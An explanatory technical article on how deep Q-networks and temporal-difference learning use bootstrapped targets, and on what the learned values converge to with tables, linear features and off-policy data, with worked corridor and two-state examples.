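# Bootstrapped temporal-difference targets and what a deep Q-network's values refer to

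## Action values and how a deep Q-network learns them

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates, for each action open to an agent, how much reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and carries on from there. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method. Its program learned seven Atari 2600 games from screen pixels and changes in score, and beat an expert human player on three of them. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2015), a follow-up paper, gave the algorithm its standard form.

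Each training step moves a deep Q-network's estimate toward a target made up of one observed reward plus the network's own current estimate of all later reward. This fits oddly with the usual description of the network as a predictor of future reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 point at every step, and each step of delay shrinks a reward by 1%. The correct estimate is 100, and the target consists of 1 observed point and 99 predicted ones. In a game where points are rare, most targets contain no observed points. Yet a network trained this way averaged 168 points at Breakout, where the human expert scored 31.

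### Return and action value

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works through a small grid world, turned on its side here to make a corridor of three cells. The agent can step left or right. Stepping right out of cell 3 reaches the goal, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping left out of cell 1 also ends the episode but gives no reward. Moves between cells give no reward either, and the episode continues.

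The return is the sum of future rewards, each discounted by a factor $\gamma$ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

An agent that walks straight from cell 1 to the goal collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its return is $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. The optimal action value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the same quantity under the best possible policy. In both cases the first action can be bad. Stepping left from cell 2 wastes a move, but an agent that plays perfectly from then on still reaches the goal on its fourth step, so $Q^*$ for that action is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73.

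| Cell and action | $Q^*$, $\gamma = 0$ | $Q^*$, $\gamma = 0.9$ | $Q^*$, $\gamma = 1$ | Coin-flip policy, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, right | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 2, left | 0 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 2, right | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3, left | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 3, right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $\gamma = 0$, only the last step before the goal has any value. With $\gamma = 1$, both directions from cell 2 have a value of 1 because both eventually lead to the goal, so the values don't help choose between them. A discount of 0.9 favours the shortest route. Murphy points out that the designer chooses $\gamma$, just as they choose the reward, so even a perfectly accurate value depends on a design decision.

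The last column holds the values for an agent that chooses each move by tossing a coin. The rewards are the same, but the values are much lower because an action's value always depends on the policy the agent follows. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, give a larger example, a five-by-five grid with the same discount. Its best cell has a value of 8.8 under a random policy and 24.4 under an optimal one.

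The greedy policy with respect to a set of values takes the highest-valued action in each state. Learning $Q^*$ is attractive because its greedy policy is optimal, and the agent can follow it without lookahead or a model of its environment.

What makes $Q^*$ learnable from single steps is the Bellman optimality equation. In words, the optimal value of an action equals, on average, the reward it brings at once plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best action in the state it leads to:

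$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ ranges over the actions available there. In the corridor, going right from cell 2 gives a reward of 0 and leads to cell 3, where the best action is worth 1, so the value of going right is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The equation replaces a sum over arbitrarily many future rewards with one reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Sutton and Barto describe Bellman equations of this kind as self-consistency conditions.

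### The algorithm

Q-learning, which predates deep networks by decades, turns the equation into an update rule. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving $r$ and arriving in $s'$, it moves one entry part of the way toward a target $y$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,y, \qquad \text{where } y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

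The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the change. The temporal-difference (TD) error is $y - Q(s,a)$, the target minus the current estimate. Bootstrapping means using a current estimate in place of the part of the return not yet observed. The idea predates Sutton (1988), which describes an earlier game-playing program that revised its evaluation of each position using the difference between that evaluation and its evaluation of the next position.

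With a table, endless practice of every action in every state and suitably shrinking learning rates, Q-learning provably reaches $Q^*$. Atari screens come in far too many varieties for a table. DQN therefore computes its values from a shared set of weights $w$, which makes it a case of function approximation: an update for one screen also changes the values of others. The network of Mnih and colleagues took in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and had one output per action. Training repeats this cycle:

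1. The agent acts. With a small probability $\varepsilon$ it takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest value. In the 2013 experiments $\varepsilon$ fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there.
2. It stores the transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer, a memory that held the most recent million frames.
3. It draws a random batch of 32 transitions from the buffer.
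4. For each one it computes the target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\bar{w})$, or simply $y = r$ if the episode ended there. The weights $\bar{w}$ belong to the target network, an older copy of the Q-network that the algorithm refreshes at intervals.
5. It adjusts $w$ by a small gradient step that moves $Q(s,a;w)$ toward $y$.

Consecutive frames look alike, and an agent that currently prefers moving left mostly sees the left side of the screen, which then dominates its training. The replay buffer addresses this by training the agent on random draws from a long memory, which breaks up the correlation and lets the agent reuse each experience many times. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind's team switched replay off.

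Replay also means that DQN learns from off-policy data, which is experience distributed differently from what the evaluated policy would produce. The buffer holds random moves and moves that older versions of the network chose, while the target is for the current greedy policy. This mismatch is harmless when values are stored in a table, because the maximum in the target doesn't depend on what the agent did next. When combined with shared weights and bootstrapping, the mismatch can make the estimates grow without limit.

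In the 2013 paper's equations, the target uses the previous iteration's weights, which are held fixed, but the pseudocode uses the current weights. Murphy credits the separate frozen copy, called the target network, to the 2015 paper, and describes the version without it as a network "chasing its own tail".

In the 2013 set-up, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, because scores vary widely in scale from game to game. Even a perfect network would therefore have predicted a discounted tally of scoring events, in which a 200-point target counted the same as a 10-point one. They acknowledged that this could hurt play.

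### Why no fixed objective is being minimised

Step 5 looks like ordinary regression, in which a program reduces the squared gap between an output and a label. The resemblance is partial, because the label contains the network's own output. If the target uses the current weights, the squared error depends on them in two places, through $Q(s,a;w)$ and through $\max_{a'} Q(s',a';w)$. DQN differentiates only the former and treats the target as a constant. The update is

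$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\delta\,\nabla_w Q(s,a;w)$$

where $\delta$ is the TD error. This is a semi-gradient, a gradient that leaves out the target's dependence on the parameters.

The corridor shows why it makes sense to leave out the target's gradient. Suppose the agent has learned that going right from cell 3 is worth 1 but still values going right from cell 2 at 0. The target for cell 2 is 0.9, and the semi-gradient update raises the value in cell 2. Following the full gradient of the squared error would also lower the value in cell 3, even though that value is already correct and based directly on an observed reward.

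The bootstrapped update, as Murphy notes, does not follow the gradient of any objective function. A target network reduces this problem but does not remove it. Between refreshes of the target network, the targets are fixed and the Q-network descends a regression loss. Each refresh changes the targets and therefore the loss, which is why Mnih and colleagues write of a sequence of loss functions. In supervised learning, a falling loss shows progress toward fixed labels, but DQN has no such measure. A small loss means only that the network's predictions are close to targets computed from rewards and a recent copy of the network.

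### Targets with more reward in them

Bootstrapping is a choice. A Monte Carlo target is the return the agent actually went on to receive, with no estimate in it. An $n$-step return lies between the two: it adds up $n$ observed rewards and bootstraps only after that,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k} \;+\; \gamma^n \max_{a} Q(s_{t+n}, a)$$

Suppose an agent partway through training estimates the value of the best action as 0.5 in cell 2 and 0.6 in cell 3, and then walks straight from cell 1 to the goal. For its first step right, the one-step target is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ and the two-step target is $0.81 \times 0.6$, about 0.49. The Monte Carlo target is 0.81, the correct value, and the agent gets it from this one episode.

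Monte Carlo targets also have drawbacks. They are available only when the episode ends, and they vary a great deal because each one sums the random outcomes of many steps. They also measure the policy that produced the data. If the agent in the corridor steps back once by accident, going from cell 1 to 2, back to 1, then to 2, 3 and the goal, its return is $0.9^4$, about 0.66. That return is accurate for the path the agent took but too low as an estimate of $Q^*$. The one-step target uses the maximum over actions in the next state, so it leaves out the later mistake. This is how Q-learning can estimate the value of a policy that no agent has ever followed, provided that the estimates it bootstraps from are sound. An $n$-step return combines observed rewards with a bootstrapped estimate, so when $n$ is large and the data are old, it also includes the mistakes of whichever earlier policy filled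 the buffer.

### Three readings of a learned value

Suppose a trained network gives an action a value of 4.2. Mnih and colleagues define their network as an approximation of $Q^*$, and on that reading 4.2 estimates the optimal return, which is what a perfect player would go on to collect. Later in the same paper they describe the output as an estimate of the discounted reward the agent can obtain "by following its policy", which is the return of the agent's own greedy policy with all its weaknesses. On a more cautious reading, the values are only a solution to their own training equation. Training compares predictions with rewards and with other predictions, so values that have stopped changing are a fixed point, a set of values that the expected update leaves unchanged. Linking them to any policy's return takes a further argument.

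The early evidence from Atari does not distinguish among these. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back once the enemy had gone. The value clearly moved with imminent reward, but this does not show whether its level matched any return. The paper also plots the average predicted value, which rose smoothly during training, beside the average score, which fluctuated. The predictions are in discounted, clipped reward and the scores are in raw game points, so the curves cannot show whether the predictions were the right size.

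If the learned values equal $Q^*$ exactly, the readings coincide, because the greedy policy then earns the optimal return and $Q^*$ solves the equation. They can also all differ, as the corridor with $\gamma = 1$ shows. Suppose stepping left from cell 1 has value 0, stepping right from cell 3 has value 1, and every other action has value 2. These values all satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. For example, stepping left from cell 3 gives no reward and leads to cell 2, where the best action has value 2. The greedy agent in cell 3 therefore always turns back from a reward of 1 toward a predicted 2. Its own return is 0, the optimal return is 1, and the value is 2. Random exploration would not correct the values, because an agent that reached the goal would receive the 1 it had predicted for that step, so the TD error would be zero.

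With a discount below 1, a loop of states that gives no reward cannot sustain nonzero values, because the value would have to shrink at every step around the loop and still return to its starting size. This holds only if the Bellman equation is satisfied exactly in every state, which is possible with a table but generally not with a network that shares weights across states.

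## How reward enters a bootstrapped target

When an agent stores its values in a table, changing one entry does not change the others. Its targets still consist mostly of its own estimates. In the task that gives a reward of 1 point at every step, those estimates supply 99 of the target's 100 points. Whether the value reflects reward at all depends on where those 99 points come from.

### Unrolling the target

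The smallest version of this task has one state and one action, which pays 1 and leads back to the same state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its true value is $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Let the agent start with a bad guess of 500 and repeatedly replace the entry with its target. One such replacement is a backup. The first gives $1 + 0.99 \times 500 = 496$. The second gives $1 + 0.99 \times 496$, or, written out,

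$$1 + 0.99\,(1 + 0.99 \times 500) = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 \times 500$$

This expression contains two observed rewards, and the guess has shrunk twice. After $k$ backups, with $r_i$ for the successive rewards and $Q_0$ for the guess, the entry is

$$Q_k = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_i + \gamma^k Q_0$$

| Backups | Part from observed rewards | Part from the guess of 500 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 495.0 | 496.0 |
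| 100 | 63.4 | 183.0 | 246.4 |
| 300 | 95.1 | 24.5 | 119.6 |
| 600 | 99.8 | 1.2 | 101.0 |

Each target adds only one new point, but the estimate inside it already contains the earlier points. After about 600 backups, the entry is within 1 of the true value, and almost all of the estimated 99 in the target is reward the agent collected earlier. The error shrinks slowly because each backup removes only 1% of what remains. When the entry is 500, it is 400 too high, yet the TD error is only −4.

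With more states and actions, a sweep backs up every entry once, using the average target where outcomes are random. After $k$ sweeps, an entry equals the best expected return over $k$ steps, plus $\gamma^k$ times the initial guess for wherever the agent ends up. In the three-cell corridor, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and all entries starting at 0, the first sweep sets the value of stepping right from cell 3 to 1. The second sets the value of stepping right from cell 2 to 0.9, and after four sweeps all six entries equal $Q^*$. Each sweep carries reward back one step, so long tasks are slow to learn.

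### Why a table has only one fixed point

Unrolling shows that the guess's influence fades, and a short argument shows that what remains must then converge to $Q^*$. Let $\mathcal{T}Q$ be the table produced by one sweep of a table $Q$. For any two tables $Q$ and $Q'$, let $d$ be the largest absolute difference between their corresponding entries.

For a given state and action, both tables' targets contain the same rewards, which cancel when one target is subtracted from the other. What remains is $\gamma$ times the difference between the best next values. If every entry in one table lies within $d$ of its counterpart in the other, the largest entries for a given state also lie within $d$ of each other. Averaging over possible next states cannot widen the gap. So after one sweep the tables disagree by at most $\gamma d$:

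$$\max_{s,a} \left| \mathcal{T}Q(s,a) - \mathcal{T}Q'(s,a) \right| \;\le\; \gamma \, \max_{s,a} \left| Q(s,a) - Q'(s,a) \right|$$

A contraction is an operation that pulls any two inputs closer together by a fixed factor. If $Q$ and $Q'$ are both fixed points, a sweep changes neither, so their distance $d$ satisfies $d \le \gamma d$. When $\gamma$ is below 1, $d$ must be 0, so the two tables are the same. The Bellman optimality equation makes $Q^*$ a fixed point, so it is the only one. Setting $Q' = Q^*$ also shows that, from any starting table, each sweep reduces the worst error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value. Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, derive both facts from the Banach fixed-point theorem.

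In a table, the values are self-consistent if and only if they equal the optimal returns. If an entry of 4.2 and all its neighbours satisfy the training equation exactly, 4.2 is the return a perfect player would expect.

### Learning from single transitions

A Q-learning agent cannot perform sweeps, because it does not know the average target. It sees one reward and one next state at a time. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that its table still converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1, under these conditions:

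- The agent stores its values in a look-up table, and rewards are bounded.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

An entry the agent never tries keeps its initial guess, and the targets of other entries still use that guess. The learning rates must have an infinite sum so that the agent can erase any starting error. Their squares must have a finite sum so that random variation in the targets eventually averages out.

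The proof contains a result that bears directly on what the values refer to. It concerns a game played with a stack of cards. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate from one experience. The newest card is on top, and the bottom card lists the initial guesses. A player in state $s$ who chooses action $a$ goes down the stack to the first card that records $a$ in $s$, then tosses a biased coin whose chance of heads is that card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state, and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player goes down to the next card that records $a$ in $s$ and tosses again. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial guess for the current state and action, and the game ends.

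Watkins and Dayan showed that after any number of updates, the Q-learning table holds exactly the optimal values of this game. So even during training, a tabular value is an expected discounted sum of rewards the agent actually received, plus whatever the bottom card still contributes. As experience accumulates, the game comes to resemble the real task and the chance of reaching the bottom card falls toward zero.

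How fast it drops out depends heavily on the learning rates. In the one-state loop, the number of updates that bring a guess of 500 to within 1 of the truth can be calculated directly:

| Learning rate at update $k$ | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 600 |
| 0.1 | about 6,000 |
| $1/(1 + 0.01k)$ | about 40,000 |
| $1/k^{0.8}$ | about 26 billion |
| $1/k$ | about $10^{260}$ |

The last three schedules meet the theorem's conditions. The constant rates do not, and succeed here only because the loop's reward never varies. Chen and Maguluri show that with random outcomes, a constant rate leaves a residual error roughly proportional to the rate. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved in *Learning Rates for Q-learning* that the time to converge can grow exponentially in $1/(1-\gamma)$ with the rate $1/k$, but grows only polynomially with rates like $1/k^{0.8}$. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive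 operators* (2019) obtained polynomial growth for the rescaled rate $1/(1+(1-\gamma)k)$, the third in the table. Values guaranteed to converge to $Q^*$ can therefore still consist almost entirely of the initial guess for any practical length of training.

Convergence proofs in reinforcement learning are easy to get wrong, and *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists several published ones with serious gaps. It also gives a proof for Q-learning that a computer has checked line by line in the proof language Lean. The proof covers an agent that follows one fixed policy, can get from any state-action pair to any other, and learns at rates such as $1/(t+2)^{0.8}$ at time step $t$. The 1992 theorem lets the agent change its policy as it learns, as a deep Q-network does, provided it keeps trying every action in every state.

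### What discounting and endings contribute

Observed rewards alone do not determine the values, and the argument for uniqueness also relied on $\gamma$ being below 1. In a loop with zero reward and $\gamma = 1$, the equation is $x = 0 + x$, which any number satisfies, so an initial guess of 500 stays at 500. If the reward is 1 per step, the equation becomes $x = 1 + x$, which has no solution, and the estimate rises by 1 with every backup.

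These two cases differ from $x = 1 + 0.99x$, which also has its unknown on both sides but has exactly one solution, 100. Watkins and Dayan remark that the definition of an optimal value "might look circular" but is well defined. The equation $x = x$ fails to determine $x$ because every number satisfies it, not because it is circular. Discounting gives a single solution because the contribution of $x$ shrinks each time the equation is substituted into itself.

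An episode that must end can have the same effect. Sutton and Barto give the example of a driver who leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. The driver revises the forecast of total travel time to 40 minutes on seeing rain, 35 after a clear highway, 40 behind a slow truck and 43 on reaching the home street, and arrives after 43. The changes between successive forecasts are the TD errors: +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0. They sum to 13, the number of minutes by which the first forecast fell short of the actual time.

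In general, if the values stay fixed during an episode, the return minus the first estimate equals the discounted sum of the TD errors. So if every TD error is zero, the first estimate equals the return. This works because the forecast of remaining time on arrival is zero. Sutton and Barto allow any initial values except in terminal states, which must start at 0.

Suppose a programming error gives the states beyond both exits of the corridor a value of 5. The agent never acts in those states, so no update corrects this value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, leaving cell 1 by the left exit has a value of $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, while walking the other way to the goal has a value of $0.9^2 \times (1 + 4.5)$, or about 4.46. The greedy agent in cell 1 therefore leaves by the left exit, which gives no reward, although every reward it has observed is correct.

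Watkins and Dayan extend their theorem to $\gamma = 1$ for tasks in which the agent is certain to reach an absorbing goal state, whatever it does. The corridor does not meet this condition because an agent can move between its cells indefinitely, which is why a value of 2 could persist there without any reward to support it. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, treat a discounted task as one with a constant chance $1-\gamma$ of stopping at each step. At $\gamma = 0.99$ such a task lasts 100 steps on average, so the value of 100 in the one-state loop is the expected number of points earned before the task stops.

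### Observed paths and recombined paths

A Monte Carlo estimate averages the returns of episodes that took place. TD learning uses the same rewards but averages over more paths. Suppose the corridor agent has recorded just two episodes. In one it starts in cell 1, steps right, steps back and leaves by the left exit, for a return of 0. In the other it starts in cell 3, steps left, then walks right to the goal, for a return of 0.81. No episode runs from cell 1 to the goal. Replaying these transitions until the values settle gives the following, where the Monte Carlo column averages the returns that followed each episode's first visit to a cell:

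| Cell | Monte Carlo | TD, averaging over recorded actions | Q-learning, best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 1 |

Both episodes pass through cell 2, so an agent that arrived there from cell 1 could have continued as the other episode did. TD learning includes that continuation, and cell 1 gets a positive value. *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (Greydanus and Olah, 2019) describes this as averaging over all the paths formed by switching between episodes where they cross. Q-learning keeps only the highest-valued path at each crossing, and its column matches $Q^*$ exactly. Every value in that column is the single reward of 1 in the data, discounted by its distance along a path whose steps all occurred, though possibly never in one episode.

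Cheikhi and Russo measured how much recombination helps when estimating the value of a fixed policy. One of their examples is a shop testing 100 versions of a web page, all leading to the same checkout page. A Monte Carlo estimate for one version uses only the few sales among visitors who saw it. The TD estimate multiplies that version's click rate by the sale rate at checkout, estimated from visitors to all 100 versions. In a simulated 120-step process where paths crossed often, TD's mean squared error was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's. The two methods gave identical estimates when paths from different starting points never met before the end.

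In the checkout example, if visitors who saw a misleading page are less likely to complete the purchase, the checkout page is not really one state, and pooling its visitors biases the estimate for every version. A table merges paths only where the designer has given two situations the same entry, but a neural network with shared parameters also merges situations that it represents similarly. Greydanus and Olah found that TD learning amplifies the errors from incorrect merging far more than Monte Carlo does.

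## What the values converge to when states share parameters

A table can store any set of values, so repeated backups can bring it to $Q^*$. A network's values share weights, so it can't represent every set of values. If training converges, it converges to a compromise that depends on how often each state appears in the data as well as on the rewards.

Most of the theory covers linear function approximation. The designer chooses fixed features $\phi_i$, numbers that describe each state and action, and the agent learns one weight for each:

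$$Q_w(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

A deep Q-network also learns its features, so theorems about linear agents apply to it only by analogy.

### Backup and regression

With fewer features than state-action pairs, an agent can express only some sets of values. The average targets that a backup $\mathcal{T}$ produces are usually not among them. Regression then picks the expressible values closest to the targets in squared distance, counting each state-action pair in proportion to its share $d$ of the data. Mathematicians call this step a projection, $\Pi_d$. Backup followed by projection leaves the values unchanged when

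$$Q_w = \Pi_d\,\mathcal{T} Q_w$$

This is the projected Bellman equation, and its solutions are the fixed points of TD learning with linear features. The semi-gradient update has the same fixed points because its expected step is zero exactly when regression on the current targets would leave the values unchanged. DQN follows a similar pattern, where each refresh of its target network amounts to a new backup.

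### Two states and one weight

In state A the agent receives a reward of 0 and moves to state B. In B it receives 1 and the episode ends. The agent has no choices to make. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the true values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. Suppose the agent uses a single weight $w$ as the value of both states.

A backup turns the pair $(w, w)$ into $(0.9w, 1)$. No single number fits both targets, so regression averages them. If a fraction $p$ of the data comes from A, the new weight is $p \times 0.9w + (1-p) \times 1$. With $p = 0.5$ and a starting guess of 0.5, the weight goes to 0.725, then 0.826, then 0.872, and levels off at 0.909. In general the fixed point is

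$$w = \frac{1-p}{1-0.9p}$$

A Monte Carlo agent with the same single weight regresses onto the observed returns, 0.9 and 1, and arrives at $1 - 0.1p$.

| Share of data from A | TD fixed point | Monte Carlo regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.950 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.910 |
| 0.99 | 0.092 | 0.901 |

Every complete episode from A visits each state once, so in on-policy data half of the transitions start at A ($p = 0.5$) and the TD value is reasonable. A replay buffer can hold far fewer transitions from B, for instance if older policies usually took a different action there. At $p = 0.99$ the TD value is about a tenth of either true value, even though every recorded reward is correct and the agent has seen B's reward many times. The Monte Carlo value stays between 0.9 and 1 for any mix because its labels do. The TD label for A is $0.9w$, which is below the current weight $w$, so updates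 from A lower the weight and only updates from B raise it.

The TD errors are not zero at this fixed point. At $p = 0.9$, each transition from A has an error of −0.053 and each transition from B has an error of +0.474. There are nine transitions from A for every one from B, so the errors cancel and the weight does not change.

### Value error, Bellman error and projected Bellman error

The example separates three quantities that are all zero at the same solution when values are stored in a table. Value error is the gap between an estimate and the true value. Bellman error is the gap between an estimate and its own average target. Projected Bellman error is the gap between the estimates and the targets after regression has projected the targets onto the set of values the shared parameters can express.

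At $p = 0.9$ the estimate for A is 0.374 too low, but its Bellman error is only 0.053, because A's target depends on the estimate for B, which is also too low. The projected Bellman error is exactly zero. *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point or minimize the Bellman Residual?* (Scherrer, 2010) shows that the mean squared Bellman error is the sum of two orthogonal parts, the mean squared projected error and the mean squared distance between the targets and their projection. TD learning removes only the projected part, so a projected error of zero gives no information about how much the regression had to discard.

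### The process whose values these are

The weight 0.526 is wrong for both A and B, but it is the correct value for a task in which A and B are merged into one state. On each step of that task, the agent gets nothing and stays with probability $p$, or gets 1 and finishes with probability $1-p$. The value $x$ of the merged state satisfies $x = p \times 0.9x + (1-p)$, which is the equation for $w$. In the real task, the reward is never more than one step away. In the merged task with $p = 0.99$, the agent waits through 99 empty steps on average, so the correct discounted value is only 0.092.

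Parr, Li and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*, proved the general version for a fixed policy. Take the agent's features and fit two least-squares predictors to the data, one for the immediate reward ($r_\Phi$) and one for the features of the next state ($P_\Phi$). Together they form a small linear model of the environment. Solving that model exactly gives

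$$w = (I - \gamma P_\Phi)^{-1}\, r_\Phi$$

and these are the same weights as the TD fixed point. In the two-state example the single feature is always 1, the model predicts a reward of $1-p$ and a next feature of $p$, and the formula returns $(1-p)/(1-0.9p)$. An agent that never builds a model thus ends up with the values that a planner would compute from the best linear one.

The theorem also splits the Bellman error into the model's error about rewards and its error about next features. If the current features predict the next features perfectly, the fixed point is the true discounted sum of an approximate reward, the closest to the real reward that the features can express. The two errors can cancel. For example, if a single feature equals the true value function, the fixed point is exact even though the model predicts both rewards and next features badly.

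Parr and colleagues point out that $P_\Phi$ predicts features and need not contain transition probabilities, so the word "process" needs some care. An example that Scherrer adapts from the 1990s shows what can go wrong. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. The only feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so the agent's values are $w$ and $2w$, and the data come equally from both states. Every step gives a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, so both true values are 10. The closest values the agent can represent are 6 and 12. The fixed point is $w = 3/(5-6\gamma) = -7.5$, which gives values of −7.5 and −15 even though every reward is positive.

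The fitted model explains the negative sign. It predicts that the feature grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, so with a discount of 0.9 each predicted reward counts 1.08 times as much as the one before, and the total discounted reward is infinite. The fixed-point equation still has a solution, −7.5, but this is not a discounted sum of rewards in any process. According to Parr and colleagues, the solution can be interpreted as such a sum only when the long-run growth factor of $P_\Phi$ (its spectral radius) is below $1/\gamma$. At $\gamma = 5/6$ the growth and the discount cancel exactly and the equation has no solution. At larger $\gamma$, an agent that repeats backup and regression never reaches the fixed point, because its values grow without limit.

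Hidden information also merges states. An Atari network sees only four frames, and two situations that differ in some earlier event can produce the same four. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) studies linear TD learning when what the agent observes does not determine what comes next. If the experience settles into stable long-run averages and its dependence on the past fades fast enough, the weights converge to the projected fixed point of an artificial process, whose rewards and transition probabilities are the long-run averages given each observation. The paper bounds the value error relative to this artificial process. It establishes how far the artificial process's values are from the real return only for partially observed tasks where the agent acts on a finite memory of recent observations.

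Scherrer showed that, for a fixed policy, the TD solution is an oblique projection of the true values onto the set of value functions the agent can represent. Doubling every reward therefore still doubles the learned values, and if the true values are representable and the solution is unique, the agent learns them exactly. Otherwise, the angle of the projection, which depends on the features and the data, determines how distorted the learned values are.

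### How far the fixed point can lie from the truth

*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proves that linear TD learning converges with probability 1 to the only solution of the projected Bellman equation when the data come from the policy under evaluation. The result applies to an agent that follows one endless trajectory through a process that keeps returning to every state.

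The proof measures the distance between two sets of values by the squared difference in each state, averaged according to how often the policy visits that state. Following the policy for one step does not change these visit frequencies, so averaging over next states cannot increase the distance. Projection cannot increase it either, because it finds the nearest representable values under the same distance. The discount multiplies the differences by $\gamma$, so backup and projection together are a contraction, as the backup alone is for a table.

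Their bound, which *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, the conference version, also states, compares the fixed point with the best the features could do:

$$\lVert V_w - V_\pi \rVert \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert \Pi V_\pi - V_\pi \rVert$$

Here $V_\pi$ holds the true state values and $\Pi V_\pi$ the closest values the shared parameters can express. Scherrer quotes a sharper factor, $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the original factor is 100 and the sharper one is about 7. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also treat TD($\lambda$), which averages $n$-step targets of every length, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ for each extra step. The factor in their bound becomes $(1-\lambda\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.9 cuts it from 100 to about 11, and at $\lambda = 1$ the agent reaches the best fit. Including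 more observed reward in the target tightens the bound but makes the targets noisier.

In the two-state example with on-policy data ($p = 0.5$), the TD solution's root-mean-square error is 1.3 times that of the best fit, below the sharper bound of 2.3 for $\gamma = 0.9$. The ratio rises to about 13 at $p = 0.9$ and about 81 at $p = 0.99$. Neither bound applies in these two cases because the data no longer match the policy.

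Kolter (2011), in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD*, showed that off-policy error can be arbitrarily large even when the features are almost perfect. In his example, two states each lead to either state with equal probability, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the true values are 1 and 1.05. The single feature is 1 in the first state and 1.051 in the second, so a weight of 1 gives values correct to within 0.001. On-policy data contain both states equally often, and the fixed point has a weight of 0.998. If the first state makes up 0.71 of the data, the fixed-point values are 3.7 and 3.9. At 0.712, they are −5.3 and −5.5. As the proportion approaches a value between these two, the solution diverges.

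Kolter concluded that it is not enough for an off-policy algorithm to converge, because the solution it converges to may be arbitrarily bad. His paper identifies a set of data distributions, including but not limited to the on-policy one, for which the solution's error is bounded. It proposes reweighting the recorded samples so that their distribution falls within this set.

### Minimising the Bellman error instead

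One way to deal with a target that moves with the weights is to minimise the Bellman error itself, following its full gradient through both the prediction and the target. Baird proposed this method, called Bellman-residual minimisation, in 1995. Its objective is fixed, so it cannot diverge as TD learning can. In the two-state example it gives $w = (1-p)/(1-0.99p)$, which is 0.990, 0.917 and 0.503 for the three mixes in the table. These values are about as good as TD's at $p = 0.5$ and much better at the other two mixes.

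Minimising the Bellman error directly is difficult because the error compares an estimate with an average target, and squaring an average without bias takes two independent samples of the next state. An agent usually has only one. If it minimises the squared single-sample error instead, it also penalises the variance of the targets, and so learns values that understate the real differences between good and bad outcomes.

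Scherrer compared the two approaches for a fixed policy. Bellman-residual minimisation guarantees that the value error is at most a constant times the Bellman error, where the constant depends on $\gamma$ and on how strongly the transitions concentrate on particular states. TD has no such guarantee in general. In the example with features 1 and 2, the residual solution is closer to the true values than the TD solution for every reward and discount, but with a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$ it still assigns both states negative values, −0.9 and −1.8.

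TD does better in a different example, where the features can represent the values of later states exactly but those of earlier states only roughly. TD learns the later values exactly. The residual method makes them less accurate, because a wrong value at a later state can reduce the Bellman error at an earlier one. The later values may be the ones that matter, since an agent chooses by comparing futures.

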